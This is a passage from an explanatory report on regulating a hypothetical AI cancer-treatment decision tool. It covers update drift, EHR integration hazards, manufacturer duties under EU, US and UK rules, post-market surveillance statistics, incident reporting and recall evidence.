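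Scheduled retraining with a locked test set is the better choice for both functions. Continuous learning is easier to defend when the outcome is known quickly and the manufacturer can test every update automatically before it reaches patients.

### When small changes add up

Small changes that are each acceptable can add up to one that nobody would have accepted in a single update. Suppose the manufacturer compared each new version of F2 only with the previous one and allowed sensitivity to fall by up to 2 percentage points each time. After five updates, sensitivity could drop from 90% to 80%, which would double the number of missed recurrences.

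This is why the sample plan also compares each version with the original. Afdideh and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on a model that predicts sepsis, using a scenario designed to make the model slightly worse. The retrained model detected 70.2% of cases, which was above the absolute minimum of 66% but 2.1 percentage points below the original's 72.3%. The allowed fall was 1.5 points, so their software sent the model to clinicians for review.

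Their results also show why a new version should not be compared only with the original. The previous version detected 80.9% of cases, so hospitals switching from it to the new one would have seen detection fall by 10.7 percentage points. Some of this was a trade-off for higher specificity, which rose from 88.1% to 95.0%, but users would still have faced a considerable change.

A fixed test set becomes less relevant as it ages. If F2's test patients all had surgery 15 years ago, good results may be weak evidence of how it performs on patients today. The manufacturer should therefore keep the original model as well as the original test set, and run it and the new model on data from recent patients.

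American rules contain safeguards against gradual change. Under the 2017 guide, a manufacturer compares its changed software with the version the FDA last cleared, not with its latest release. A competitor that cites a device with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as the basis for its own 510(k) must also compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. However, when a manufacturer later submits another change to its device, the FDA does not intend to reassess whether updates already made under the plan were adequate.

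In the EU, the main safeguard is the renewal of the certificate every five years, when the notified body can look at all the changes together. If the Commission's proposal replaces renewal with periodic reviews, the notified body should use those reviews to compare the current software with the originally certified version.

Accuracy tests will not detect every kind of gradual change. Over two years, the manufacturer might shorten F3's drafts, move the list of contraindications behind a button, put the proposed treatment in bold and place the "sign" button next to it. Each change meets a reasonable request from users, and none affects the language model. But oncologists may now sign drafts they would once have checked. To find out, the manufacturer would have to repeat its original study with planted errors and see whether doctors still catch as many.

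## Connecting the tool to electronic health records

When a hospital connects the example tool to an electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds patients' records, the tool's results can change even if the manufacturer leaves it unchanged, because it then calculates from whatever the EHR sends. For example, if a laboratory switches from millimetres to centimetres, F1's survival estimates can change.

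### How the link works

Most new connections to electronic health records (EHRs) use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data over the web. FHIR divides a record into resources, with one type for the patient, another for a diagnosis, and another for a single finding, such as a tumour's size. A finding can include a code for what it describes, a value, a unit of measurement, a date and a status such as preliminary, final or amended. The unit is optional unless the two systems follow a stricter version of the standard, called a profile. mCODE is a set of profiles for cancer data, but an EHR that supports FHIR does not necessarily support mCODE.

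A companion standard, SMART App Launch, opens an outside application from within the EHR:

1. The oncologist opens a patient's record and clicks the tool's button.
2. The EHR opens the tool and gives it the address of the data server and a code for this session.
3. The tool requests permission to read certain kinds of data, such as findings and diagnoses.
4. The EHR checks what the oncologist may see, then returns a temporary key and the patient's identifier.
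5. The tool uses the key to fetch the data and runs its three functions.

With SMART, the oncologist has to remember to open the tool. CDS Hooks, another standard, lets the EHR call the tool automatically at set moments, such as when a clinician opens a record or is about to sign an order. The tool returns a short "card" containing information, a suggestion or a link to the full tool. If an oncologist orders chemotherapy for a patient with no HER2 result, a card could flag the missing result.

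The tool can also write results back to the record, such as F2's risk as a new finding or F3's signed proposal as a document. EHRs usually restrict writing more than reading because a wrong entry can mislead everyone who later opens the record. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from the US office that sets certification criteria for EHRs, prioritizes moving FHIR interfaces beyond read-only access.

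Every result the tool writes should include the software version, the inputs and the time. Otherwise readers may mistake F2's 14% for a measurement, and it will stay in the record after a pathologist has corrected the grade it was based on.

### Typing values in or importing them

Importing data removes typing errors. If a clinician types ten values and gets each one wrong 1% of the time, about 10% of patients will have at least one wrong value.

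A typing error affects one patient, while an error in the mapping (the table that matches the hospital's data fields to the tool's) affects every patient whose data pass through it. If the error concerns a laboratory that handles a fifth of the hospital's patients, all of those patients may get wrong results, probably in the same direction. People also resolve small ambiguities without thinking. A clinician who reads "2.0 cm" types 20 into a field for millimetres, but software does this only if a developer has programmed the conversion.

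Importing is still better, because the hospital can test a mapping before using it and correct an error once for everyone. The tool should also allow manual entry, with the same input checks, for when the link fails.

### Hazards at the link

| Hazard | How it shows | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | The oncologist opens another record, but the tool still displays the previous patient | The tool shows the name and date of birth, closes when the record changes, and writes only to the record it read |
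| Stale results | F1 uses the grade from the biopsy, although a pathologist has since graded the surgical specimen | The tool checks each result's date, specimen and status, and recalculates before anyone signs |
| Missing fields | F3 lists no contraindications because the diagnoses never arrived | The tool withholds the result or states what is missing, and never fills in a default |
| Changed staging edition | F3 selects a guideline passage for the wrong stage | The tool rejects a stage that arrives without its edition |
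| Duplicate alerts | The EHR and the tool both prompt for the same genetic test, and clinicians dismiss both unread | The hospital chooses which system alerts, and the alert appears once per decision |

The tool can also use the wrong tumour data for the right patient. A woman with cancer in both breasts has two sizes and two grades in her record, and a program that takes the latest value of each may combine the size of one tumour with the grade of the other. F1 should take all its tumour findings from the same specimen.

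The same tumour can have different stages under different editions of the American staging manual. Under the seventh edition, a 2.5 cm tumour that has not spread to the lymph nodes is stage IIA. The eighth edition, in use since 2018, also uses grade, hormone receptors and HER2. If the same tumour is low-grade, hormone-sensitive and HER2-negative, the stage assigned after surgery is IA. F1 avoids the problem by using size and node count, but F3 reads clinic letters, which may give a stage without the edition.

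Duplicate alerts, which seem less serious than the other hazards, make clinicians more likely to ignore important warnings. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

### A 2.0 cm tumour read as 2 mm

Suppose a laboratory sends a tumour's size as "2.0" in one field and "cm" in another. The hospital's mapping passes on only the number, and F1 treats it as millimetres.

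Suppose also that, in F1's formula, the death rate from breast cancer is proportional to tumour size to the power of 0.75, and that chemotherapy reduces the rate by a quarter. Entering a tenth of the true size divides the rate by 10^0.75, or about 5.6. If the patient's correct ten-year survival with surgery alone is 82%, ignoring other causes of death, her cumulative death rate is −ln(0.82), or 0.198. The error reduces this to 0.035 and raises her predicted survival to 96.5%.

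| Size F1 uses | Survival with surgery alone | Survival with chemotherapy added | Benefit of chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm (correct) | 82.0% | 86.2% | 4.2 percentage points |
| 2 mm (wrong) | 96.5% | 97.4% | 0.9 percentage points |

If the hospital discusses chemotherapy only when the expected benefit is at least 3 points, the error means nobody will raise it with this patient. The output does not look suspicious, because 96.5% is a normal result for a very small tumour.

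A simple range check would also miss the error, because pathologists do find 2 mm tumours. It should warn about the opposite error, such as a 20 mm tumour that arrives as 200 mm.

The most effective control is for the input checker to reject any size without a unit and convert the others itself. As a second check, the tool can compare the size with the pathologist's T category, which depends on size. A 2.0 cm tumour is T1c and a 2 mm tumour is T1a, so the wrong size would conflict with the category. This check fails if the hospital's system calculates the category from the same wrong number.

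The tool should also display the original text, "2.0 cm", beside the value it used. Some oncologists will notice a discrepancy, but the manufacturer should not rely on them to do so.

The hospital should send test reports from every laboratory through the link before anyone uses the results. The manufacturer's test on 500 patients would not reveal a unit error if those patients' laboratories all reported in millimetres. After installation, a sudden drop in the average tumour size from one laboratory would be a strong sign of this error.

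### How prediction tools have performed after installation

Prediction tools can work well in an EHR. The University of Pennsylvania built one into its record system to identify cancer patients at high risk of dying within 180 days, so that clinicians could discuss their wishes with them. In a study of 24,582 patients, Manz and colleagues (*JAMA Oncology*, 2020) found that the tool ranked pairs of patients correctly by risk 89% of the time, about as well as in development.

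But during the COVID-19 pandemic, the same tool identified substantially fewer high-risk patients, and the decline lasted. Parikh and colleagues suggested in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2023 that a fall in laboratory testing may have contributed. Overall ranking and calibration did not decline markedly, so a hospital that monitored only those measures could have missed the problem.

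In a study outside oncology, Ötleş and colleagues tested a model for predicting hospital-acquired infections at the University of Michigan in 2021. It ranked patients correctly 77.8% of the time on past data and 76.7% on live data. The researchers attributed most of this small drop to differences in how the research and live systems extracted and processed the data, rather than to changes in the patients.

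The best-known disappointment is a sepsis model from Epic, a large American EHR vendor. Epic had reported that the model ranked patients correctly 76% to 83% of the time, but Wong and colleagues found that it did so only 63% of the time at Michigan's hospitals (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021). The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The EHR connection may not have caused the poorer results, since the researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic and studied different patients.

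The example tool's manufacturer should ask each hospital to run the tool on live data before clinicians see any results. Someone then enters the same patients' data by hand from the original reports and compares the two sets of results. If the link produces a wrong result for 3% of patients, comparing 100 patients gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong result.

### Where the device ends

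A module with a medical purpose is a medical device, even if it is part of a plain record system that is not. The MDCG's example is a module that suggests dose changes for patients with kidney impairment. The MDR does not cover a standard interface that only transfers laboratory data to the EHR or converts their format.

The manufacturer must still show that the device works safely with the systems around it. If the device operates through the screen of a host system, the MDCG requires the manufacturer to assess that screen in its usability and clinical performance evaluations, even if the host is not a device. For example, F2 might return "9%, low risk, unreliable over age 80", and an EHR might cut this to "9%, low risk" to fit a column.

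A company of ten people cannot test every hospital's version of every EHR. It can reduce the work by opening the tool in its own window through SMART and using CDS Hooks cards only as links to that window. The company would then control how the results appear, but clinicians would need an extra click.

### Who is the manufacturer

A working installation usually has parts from three organisations.

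| Part | Supplier | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The EHR and its FHIR interface | EHR vendor | Answers for the EHR, and is a device manufacturer only for modules with a medical purpose |
| F1, F2, F3 and the input checker | Tool maker | Manufacturer under the MDR |
| The mapping from local laboratory fields | Hospital | Follows the manufacturer's installation instructions and tests the result |

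Under Article 16 of the MDR, another organisation takes on the manufacturer's duties if it:

- sells the device under its own name, unless it has an agreement under which the label names the original manufacturer
- changes the intended purpose
- modifies the device in a way that may affect its compliance.

An EHR vendor that sold F1 under its own brand without such an agreement would therefore become its manufacturer. A hospital does not become the manufacturer by following the instructions to match its "tumour size" field to the tool's. It probably would if it changed F2's low-risk threshold, because the clinical evidence would no longer apply. The hospital would then find it hard to use the exemption for tools that hospitals make themselves, since the original tool is an equivalent product already on the market.

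The law is less clear about changes outside the tool. Suppose a hospital's script replaces missing HER2 results with "negative" before the data reach the input checker. The hospital has not altered the device, but it has defeated one of the device's main risk controls. The manufacturer should prohibit such scripts in its installation instructions and, where possible, have the tool fetch results directly from their source.

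A contract should also specify who must report changes and to whom. The vendor may upgrade the EHR or the laboratory may replace its reporting system, and either change can break a working mapping. The hospital is usually the only party that knows about both, so it should notify the manufacturer and repeat the installation tests.

### What the MDR requires of the link

Annex I of the MDR requires devices that work with other products to do so reliably and safely. The manufacturer must reduce risks from harmful interactions between its software and the IT environment. It must also specify the minimum hardware, network characteristics and security measures that the software needs.

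For the example tool, the manufacturer could meet much of this with an installation guide that lists the EHR and FHIR versions tested, the required fields with their codes and units, and what the tool does if the connection fails halfway through. "Compatible with FHIR" would be too vague, because two hospitals can both use FHIR but record tumour size differently.

### The European Health Data Space

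The European Union's Health Data Space Regulation, 2025/327, will standardise part of what EHRs send. Every EHR system will need one component that imports and exports data in a common European format and another that logs who accessed which patient's data. According to the European Commission's *Certification of EHR systems*, vendors will have to test both components before sale and affix a CE mark. This mark does not mean that the EHR is a medical device.

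| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | General application of the regulation, and the deadline for the Commission's detailed specifications |
| 26 March 2029 | Requirements for patient summaries, electronic prescriptions and records of dispensed medicines |
| 26 March 2031 | Requirements for medical images, test results and discharge reports, and for EHRs that hospitals build themselves or use as an online service |

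Patient summaries include coded diagnoses, so F3 in the example tool could receive a record of heart failure in the common format from 2029. Pathology findings most naturally count as test results, so F1 may not receive tumour size and node count in that format until 2031. Until then, the manufacturer will need a separate mapping for most hospitals.

The regulation affects device manufacturers only if they claim that their product is interoperable with the EHR's two standard components. They must then prove that the product meets the relevant requirements, in addition to those of the MDR, but they do not have to use the official testing environment. Article 27 refers to the section of Annex II on interoperability, but the logging requirements are in the next section. Manufacturers that make the claim should plan to meet the requirements in both sections.

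A manufacturer could avoid these duties by connecting through a vendor's own interface and making no such claim. This may be lawful, but hospitals are likely to prefer products that support the common format.

The example tool is better understood as a device that may claim interoperability than as an EHR system, and the MDCG treats such devices as a separate case. The definition of an EHR system could literally include the tool, because it imports and displays test results for use in patient care, but the special rule for devices would then cover little.

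The regulation also creates a new hazard. Patients will be able to restrict access to parts of their records, and clinicians will not be able to see that anything is restricted. If a patient hides a diagnosis of heart failure, F3 will receive the same data as for a patient with a healthy heart. F3 should report "no contraindications found in the available records", never "no contraindications", and the oncologist should still ask the patient.

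Patients will also be able to add information to their own records, and the system must distinguish it from professionals' entries. F3 should preserve that distinction so that the tumour board can tell a patient's account of an old heart problem from a cardiologist's diagnosis.

### American certification rules

American EHR certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare programmes. ONC (2024) added a criterion for "decision support interventions", which include prediction tools. JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework* gives 31 December 2024 as the compliance date.

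The criterion required certified EHRs with a prediction tool to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, known as source attributes or a "model card". These included the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, training data, validation, performance and known risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). EHR developers also had to manage the tool's risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the information requirement applied when the EHR developer supplied the tool as part of the certified product. The requirement would therefore have covered F2 if an EHR vendor had included it in its system, but not if a hospital had bought and connected it separately.

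ONC's final rule of 26 October 2026 removes the model card requirement, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. In December 2025, ONC had proposed eliminating 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven. The final rule eliminates 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), which *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes as a significant retreat from the proposal. Most of the rule takes effect around 27 December 2026, and some parts on 1 January 2027.

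ONC argued in its proposal that the cards had no demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. But the requirement had applied for only about a year when ONC proposed to drop it, which left little time to show a benefit. Few clinicians may read 31 items about a risk score during a consultation, but a card could still be useful to the hospital committee that chooses a tool.

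The change matters more for tools that reach hospitals without FDA review, as F1 probably could, because manufacturers of FDA-reviewed devices still have to provide labelling and evidence. A hospital can still demand the same information in its contract, and the 31 attributes remain a useful checklist.

### England's clinical safety standards

England has separate standards for the supplier and the hospital, and both also cover medical devices. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to manage clinical risks, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires the organisation using the system to assess and manage the risks of its own installation.

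This division suits the problem of the 2 mm tumour. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer would identify a wrong unit as a hazard and build the input checker. Under DCB0160, the hospital would find out which of its laboratories report in centimetres and test each one. The hospital would still need to do this if the tool had a CE mark or its British equivalent, because the manufacturer cannot know how every hospital's laboratories format their reports.

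NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of both standards, which date from 2018. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* is less precise and tells developers that the standards are legally required. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to be binding, including on IT suppliers. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

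NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers before the consultation. All the groups supported keeping the requirements mandatory, and participants consistently thought current enforcement was too weak. They also found gaps in how the standards cover AI and interactions between complex systems. Stronger enforcement would probably matter most for hospitals, because a notified or approved body already checks the manufacturer's work on a device like the example tool, while a hospital can often connect the tool without any outside body reviewing the mapping.

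## Monitoring the tool in use

A tool's advice can get worse after a hospital installs it, because patients, laboratories and treatments change. EU law therefore requires manufacturers to keep collecting and reviewing experience with a device in use, which is called post-market surveillance. They should plan this before launch. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, which covers a regulatory sandbox for medical AI, found that controlled testing alone does not represent real-world performance well enough.

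### The plan and the periodic reports

Under Annex III of the MDR, the manufacturer's surveillance plan sets out what information to collect, how to analyse it, and which threshold values will trigger a reassessment of the device's benefits and risks. This information includes complaints, incident reports, published research and problems with similar products.

The MDCG published guidance on these plans on 19 December 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR*). It clarifies what the law means by "proactive" surveillance (Casus Consulting, *MDCG 2025-10 New MDR/IVDR Guidance on Post-Market Surveillance (PMS)*). For F2, waiting for complaints would not be enough, and the manufacturer has to find out which patients had a recurrence. Under the guidance, the results should then feed into risk management, the clinical evaluation, the instructions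 and any corrective action (IPN, *MDCG 2025-10*).

Post-market clinical follow-up is the part of the plan that gathers new clinical data. The manufacturer must either do it or justify leaving it out. For F1, the manufacturer could compare the formula with each new registry study. For F2, it needs to follow patients for years. For F3, it could repeat the planted-error study every year on the current version.

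The manufacturer also summarises its findings in a report, whose type and frequency depend on the device class.

| Class | Report | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, IVDR classes A and B | Post-market surveillance report | When necessary |
| MDR class IIa | Periodic safety update report | Every two years |
| MDR classes IIb and III, IVDR classes C and D | Periodic safety update report | Every year |

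The example tool is in class IIb, so it needs a report every year. The report should state how many patients the tool was used for, what went wrong, what the clinical follow-up found and whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The FDA does not generally require an equivalent report for devices cleared through a 510(k). From August 2028 the AI Act will also require a monitoring plan for F2 and F3, which the manufacturer can include in its existing monitoring plan.

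### Deadlines for serious incidents

Under the MDR, an incident includes a malfunction, a decline in performance or inadequate information from the manufacturer. It is serious if it directly or indirectly led, or might lead, to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. For the example tool, the relevant harm is indirect.

| Event | EU and Great Britain | United States |
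|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 2 days | 5 working days, if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm |
| Death or unexpected serious deterioration in health | 10 days | 30 days |
| Other serious incident | 15 days | 30 days |

These deadlines for a manufacturer's report run from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. In the EU, a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it on time, and can send an incomplete report first. The American 30-day rule also covers malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

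Great Britain's current surveillance rules apply to devices placed on the market or put into service there since 16 June 2025, "regardless of certification", according to the government guidance *Introduction and scope*. A CE mark therefore does not exempt the example tool from them.

### Why reports rarely reveal bad advice

Suppose a fault in F2 labels 100 patients low-risk when their true ten-year risk of recurrence is 24%, and none of them has chemotherapy. About 24 will have a recurrence within ten years. If chemotherapy would have cut the risk by a quarter, about 18 would have had one even with treatment, so the fault caused about six recurrences. Nobody can tell which six, and they may occur years apart in different hospitals.

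Each patient's record also shows a decision that an oncologist signed. The oncologist is likely to see the recurrence as bad luck or a misjudgement, and neither would lead them to report the software. ABHI, a British trade association for health technology companies, told the MHRA that device enforcement is designed for tangible failures, whereas misleading outputs, over-trust and drift cause harm indirectly. It argued that detecting such harm requires performance monitoring.

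A calculator can be wrong for a long time even if its formula is public. In 2016 the MHRA investigated errors in the version of QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator, installed in a record system that many English family doctors used. The errors had apparently gone unnoticed for years.

### Early signals for F2

Fully checking F2's predictions takes ten years. Until then, the manufacturer has to rely on proxies, which can suggest a problem but rarely prove one.

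Changes in the inputs are the earliest signal. The manufacturer can compare this quarter's patients with those in the clinical study using the population stability index, a measure from credit scoring. For each band of tumour sizes, the manufacturer subtracts the study's share of patients from this quarter's share, then multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of this quarter's share divided by the study's. The index is the sum of these products across all bands.

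| Tumour size | Clinical study | This quarter | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 mm | 25% | 45% | 0.118 |
| 11 to 20 mm | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| 21 to 50 mm | 30% | 17% | 0.074 |
| Over 50 mm | 5% | 3% | 0.010 |

The total is 0.21. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves a closer look and one above 0.25 is a large shift. The cause could be a laboratory that has started reporting in centimetres, or a screening programme that finds cancers earlier, in which case F2 may still be accurate. F2 can also become inaccurate while its inputs stay the same, for example if a new drug prevents many recurrences.

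Override rates are available within weeks. If oncologists used to recommend chemotherapy for 5% of patients labelled low-risk and now do so for 12%, they may have noticed something that F2 misses. A fall to almost zero may mean they have stopped checking its labels. The manufacturer should ask for the reason for each override, since some happen because the patient wants more treatment.

Calibration takes longer to check. The manufacturer must first work out from its original data what share of ten-year recurrences normally appears in each year. It can then compare the number of early recurrences with the number expected from F2's predictions.

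It should repeat all these checks for subgroups. If a subgroup is small, it can pool data from several years and hospitals, but the warning will then come later.

### Twelve misses in 60 recurrences

In its clinical study, F2 labelled as low-risk 10% of the patients who later had a recurrence. Suppose several hospitals follow 2,000 patients after launch, and 60 have a recurrence by the end of the third year. If F2 had labelled 12 of those 60 low-risk, that would be twice the six expected from the study.

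If F2's true miss rate is still 10% and the cases are independent, the probability of at least 12 misses in 60 patients is 0.0146, or about 1 in 69. This is the sum of C(60, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(60−k) for k from 12 to 60, where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients from 60. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 12% to 32%.

A check of overall calibration could have found nothing wrong. If F2's predictions implied 58 recurrences by this point, the total of 60 would be close to the prediction.

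The manufacturer should decide in advance how to respond to each result, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad one.

| Misses in 60 recurrences | Probability of at least this many by chance | Response in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3% | Check the inputs, software version and outcome for every missed patient |
| 12 | 1.5% | Open a formal investigation, decide whether to report, and consider withholding the low-risk label |
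| 15 | 0.07% | Withhold the low-risk label in every hospital during the investigation |

The first threshold is low to make a real increase in misses easier to detect. If the miss rate had doubled to 20%, there would be nearly an 80% chance of seeing ten or more misses, but only about a 55% chance of seeing 12 or more. The plan should also set the dates and subgroups for these checks in advance, because more checks make a false alarm more likely. If a manufacturer checked ten independent groups, each with a 1.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

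The investigation of the 12 misses starts with the individual records. Suppose seven of them come from one hospital with 15 recurrences. At a 10% miss rate, that many misses would occur by chance about three times in 10,000, so a local fault is likely. The other hospitals have five misses in 45 recurrences, or 11%, close to the expected rate. The manufacturer should switch F2 off at the first hospital, check the mapping and help identify every patient it affected.

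If the misses occur evenly across hospitals, the manufacturer has to consider the effect of treatment. Suppose 100 patients would have a recurrence without chemotherapy, and F2 flags 90 of them. If chemotherapy prevents a third of the recurrences among those 90, then 60 flagged patients and 10 unflagged ones still have a recurrence. F2 appears to miss 14% of recurrences instead of 10%, although its predictions are no worse. At that rate, 12 or more misses in 60 would occur by chance about one time in seven. The manufacturer needs to know who received chemotherapy, both in the original study and after launch. It should also take the expected miss rate from early recurrences in the original study, since these may be easier or harder to predict than later ones.

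If none of these explanations holds, F2's performance has probably declined. Because patients may have gone without chemotherapy they needed, the manufacturer must report this as a serious incident without waiting for proof. It should withhold the low-risk label until it has a corrected version. Retraining may fix the problem, but it won't help if the fault is in the data that hospitals send.

### One complaint from report to closed record

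An oncologist phones to say that F2 shows a patient's risk as 2% on her tablet and 24% on her desktop. The support team records her words, the software version, the type of screen and what she knows about the effect on patients. The reporting deadline runs from this call.

The next day, a developer reproduces the fault and finds that small screens cut off the second digit of every F2 result. Nobody knows of a harmed patient, but a doctor who reads 24% as 2% might advise against chemotherapy, so the manufacturer treats the fault as a serious incident. The manufacturer has 15 days to report the incident, or 10 if it learns that the fault may have contributed to a death or an unexpected serious deterioration.

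The manufacturer immediately turns off the small-screen view at every hospital. This is a field safety corrective action, a step to reduce the risk from a device already on the market. Manufacturers normally have to report such an action to the authorities before taking it, but in urgent cases they can act first.

On the third day, the manufacturer sends the authority an initial report and the hospitals a field safety notice. The notice identifies the affected versions, explains the fault and the risk, and asks hospitals to review patients whose results were opened on a small screen. The authority normally has a chance to comment on a draft, except in urgent cases. An email saying "we have improved the display on tablets" would be inadequate because it would give hospitals no reason to look for affected patients.

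Usage logs show that eight hospitals opened 400 results on small screens, and 130 of those results had two digits. The hospitals review these 130 patients and find three who declined chemotherapy after seeing the wrong figure. Two of the three had surgery recently enough to still start it.

The team follows the problem-resolution process in IEC 62304 and finds that its tests covered only desktop screens. It corrects the layout and adds the smallest supported screen to the requirements and system tests. It also checks F1, which displays its figures correctly. The fixed version goes out on day 12, and the final report to the authority follows once the hospitals have finished their reviews.

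The manufacturer keeps the record open until it has confirmed that every hospital received the notice and installed the fix. Six months later, it finds no similar complaints and closes the record. It also includes the incident in its next periodic report.

In the United States, the manufacturer would have 30 days to report the malfunction and ten working days from starting the correction to report the correction. The FDA could classify the correction as a recall, since American recalls include repairing a product where it is.

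### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delays or loss of function for another 44.

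Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) occurred within a year of clearance, about twice the rate that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. At the end of the study, 108 were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. An estimated 91.8% of devices went five years without a recall.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, clearance period and specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly, but call for more research. Another possible reason is that large companies have more units in use and more staff to investigate complaints. A device that has not been recalled may be safe or may lack good monitoring, because a recall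 requires somebody to notice a fault.

The study has other limits. It relied on public summaries of validation, excluded software updates not labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. It did not report separate results for cancer software.

Software faults in cancer care are easier to detect when they cause unexpected symptoms. At Panama's National Oncology Institute in 2000 and 2001, staff entered data into radiotherapy planning software in a way its developers had not foreseen. The software accepted the data and calculated treatment times that were far too long, so 28 patients received overdoses. Doctors became suspicious because patients had unusually severe bowel symptoms. A fault that leads doctors to wrongly withhold chemotherapy is harder to notice, because the patient has no such symptoms and may feel better than one who receives it.

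### The UK Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. On 10 September 2026, the Commission published 44 recommendations based on evidence from more than 12,000 people. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it wants continuous real-world monitoring throughout a device's life instead of a single approval.

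New AI models would first receive a limited authorisation for use under close supervision, and a fuller one after performing well in practice. F3 might start in three hospitals where a second oncologist checks every draft. This would produce better evidence than a laboratory test, but the first patients would bear more of the risk, so they should know they are taking part in an evaluation.

Robinson (2026) reported in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* that the Commission also recommends a way to identify AI devices and their versions after deployment. Other recommendations cover regular performance reporting, a better Yellow Card scheme (Britain's system for reporting problems with medicines and devices), fines for manufacturers that break the rules and a public search tool for safety information.

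Under the Commission's "shared-responsibility model", manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would each have their own duties. Contracts between manufacturers and providers would set out each side's risk controls, partly so that frontline staff don't carry the burden alone, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. For F2, the contract could require the hospital to report laboratory changes and recurrences, and the manufacturer to analyse them and warn other hospitals. The Commission also wants patients to be able to get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

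Sharing responsibility makes sense because neither side can monitor F2 alone. The hospital knows what happened to its patients, but only the manufacturer can compare hospitals. Each may assume the other is doing the monitoring, so a contract should name the person who does each check.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) promises draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a full timetable by spring 2027. The next phase of the AI Airlock will test post-market surveillance methods on real products. The recommendations do not add to a manufacturer's legal duties until new rules follow.

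### The FDA's work on measuring performance

The FDA is at an earlier stage. On 30 September 2025 it asked for comments on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real-world use, including how to detect drift in their inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The request imposed no monitoring duties.

In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, the head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, said the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a method for evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time. He gave no timetable or contract value, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI has also opened its device-problem reporting network to reports about AI, and has begun to receive them.

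Schabacker urged hospitals to decide before deployment who has the authority to intervene. An oncologist can reject a single draft from F3, but someone also needs the power to suspend the function across the hospital at short notice, and someone must decide when it is safe to restart. He also doubted that nominal human review offers much protection unless the hospital audits whether reviewers catch important errors.

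### Who pays for monitoring

Following patients is expensive. If a hospital data manager spends 15 minutes a year on each of F2's 2,000 patients, the work takes 500 hours a year. At €60 an hour, that costs €30,000 a year, or up to €300,000 over ten years. A company of ten people might go out of business before the results are available.

Hospitals face a similar problem when they use many products at once. A hospital that spent four hours a month checking each of 40 AI tools would need roughly one full-time employee for this work. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity and the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at scale. BMJ Group's *Regulating AI in healthcare* raises the same doubt about regulators' capacity.

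Public funding is also uncertain. In 2025 the government accepted a recommendation to commit to long-term funding for the MHRA, but only in principle, according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025). The AI Airlock has secured three more years of funding, but checking F2's predictions would take ten. Harvey warns in *Sharp focus* (2026) that monitoring will benefit patients only if someone enforces and funds it, and that a model's performance can decline for months before anyone notices.

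Cost-effectiveness is also a concern, because a tool could pass every safety check and still cost the NHS more than it is worth, especially once monitoring is counted. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* criticised the Commission's earlier summary of evidence for including little on cost-effectiveness.

In a fair division of costs, the manufacturer would pay for analysing its own device and for the hospital time this takes. Public money should pay for linking cancer registries to treatment records, because every maker of a recurrence predictor needs the same outcome data and collecting it separately would be wasteful. The manufacturer will pass some of its costs on to hospitals, but the price will then at least reflect the cost of safe use.

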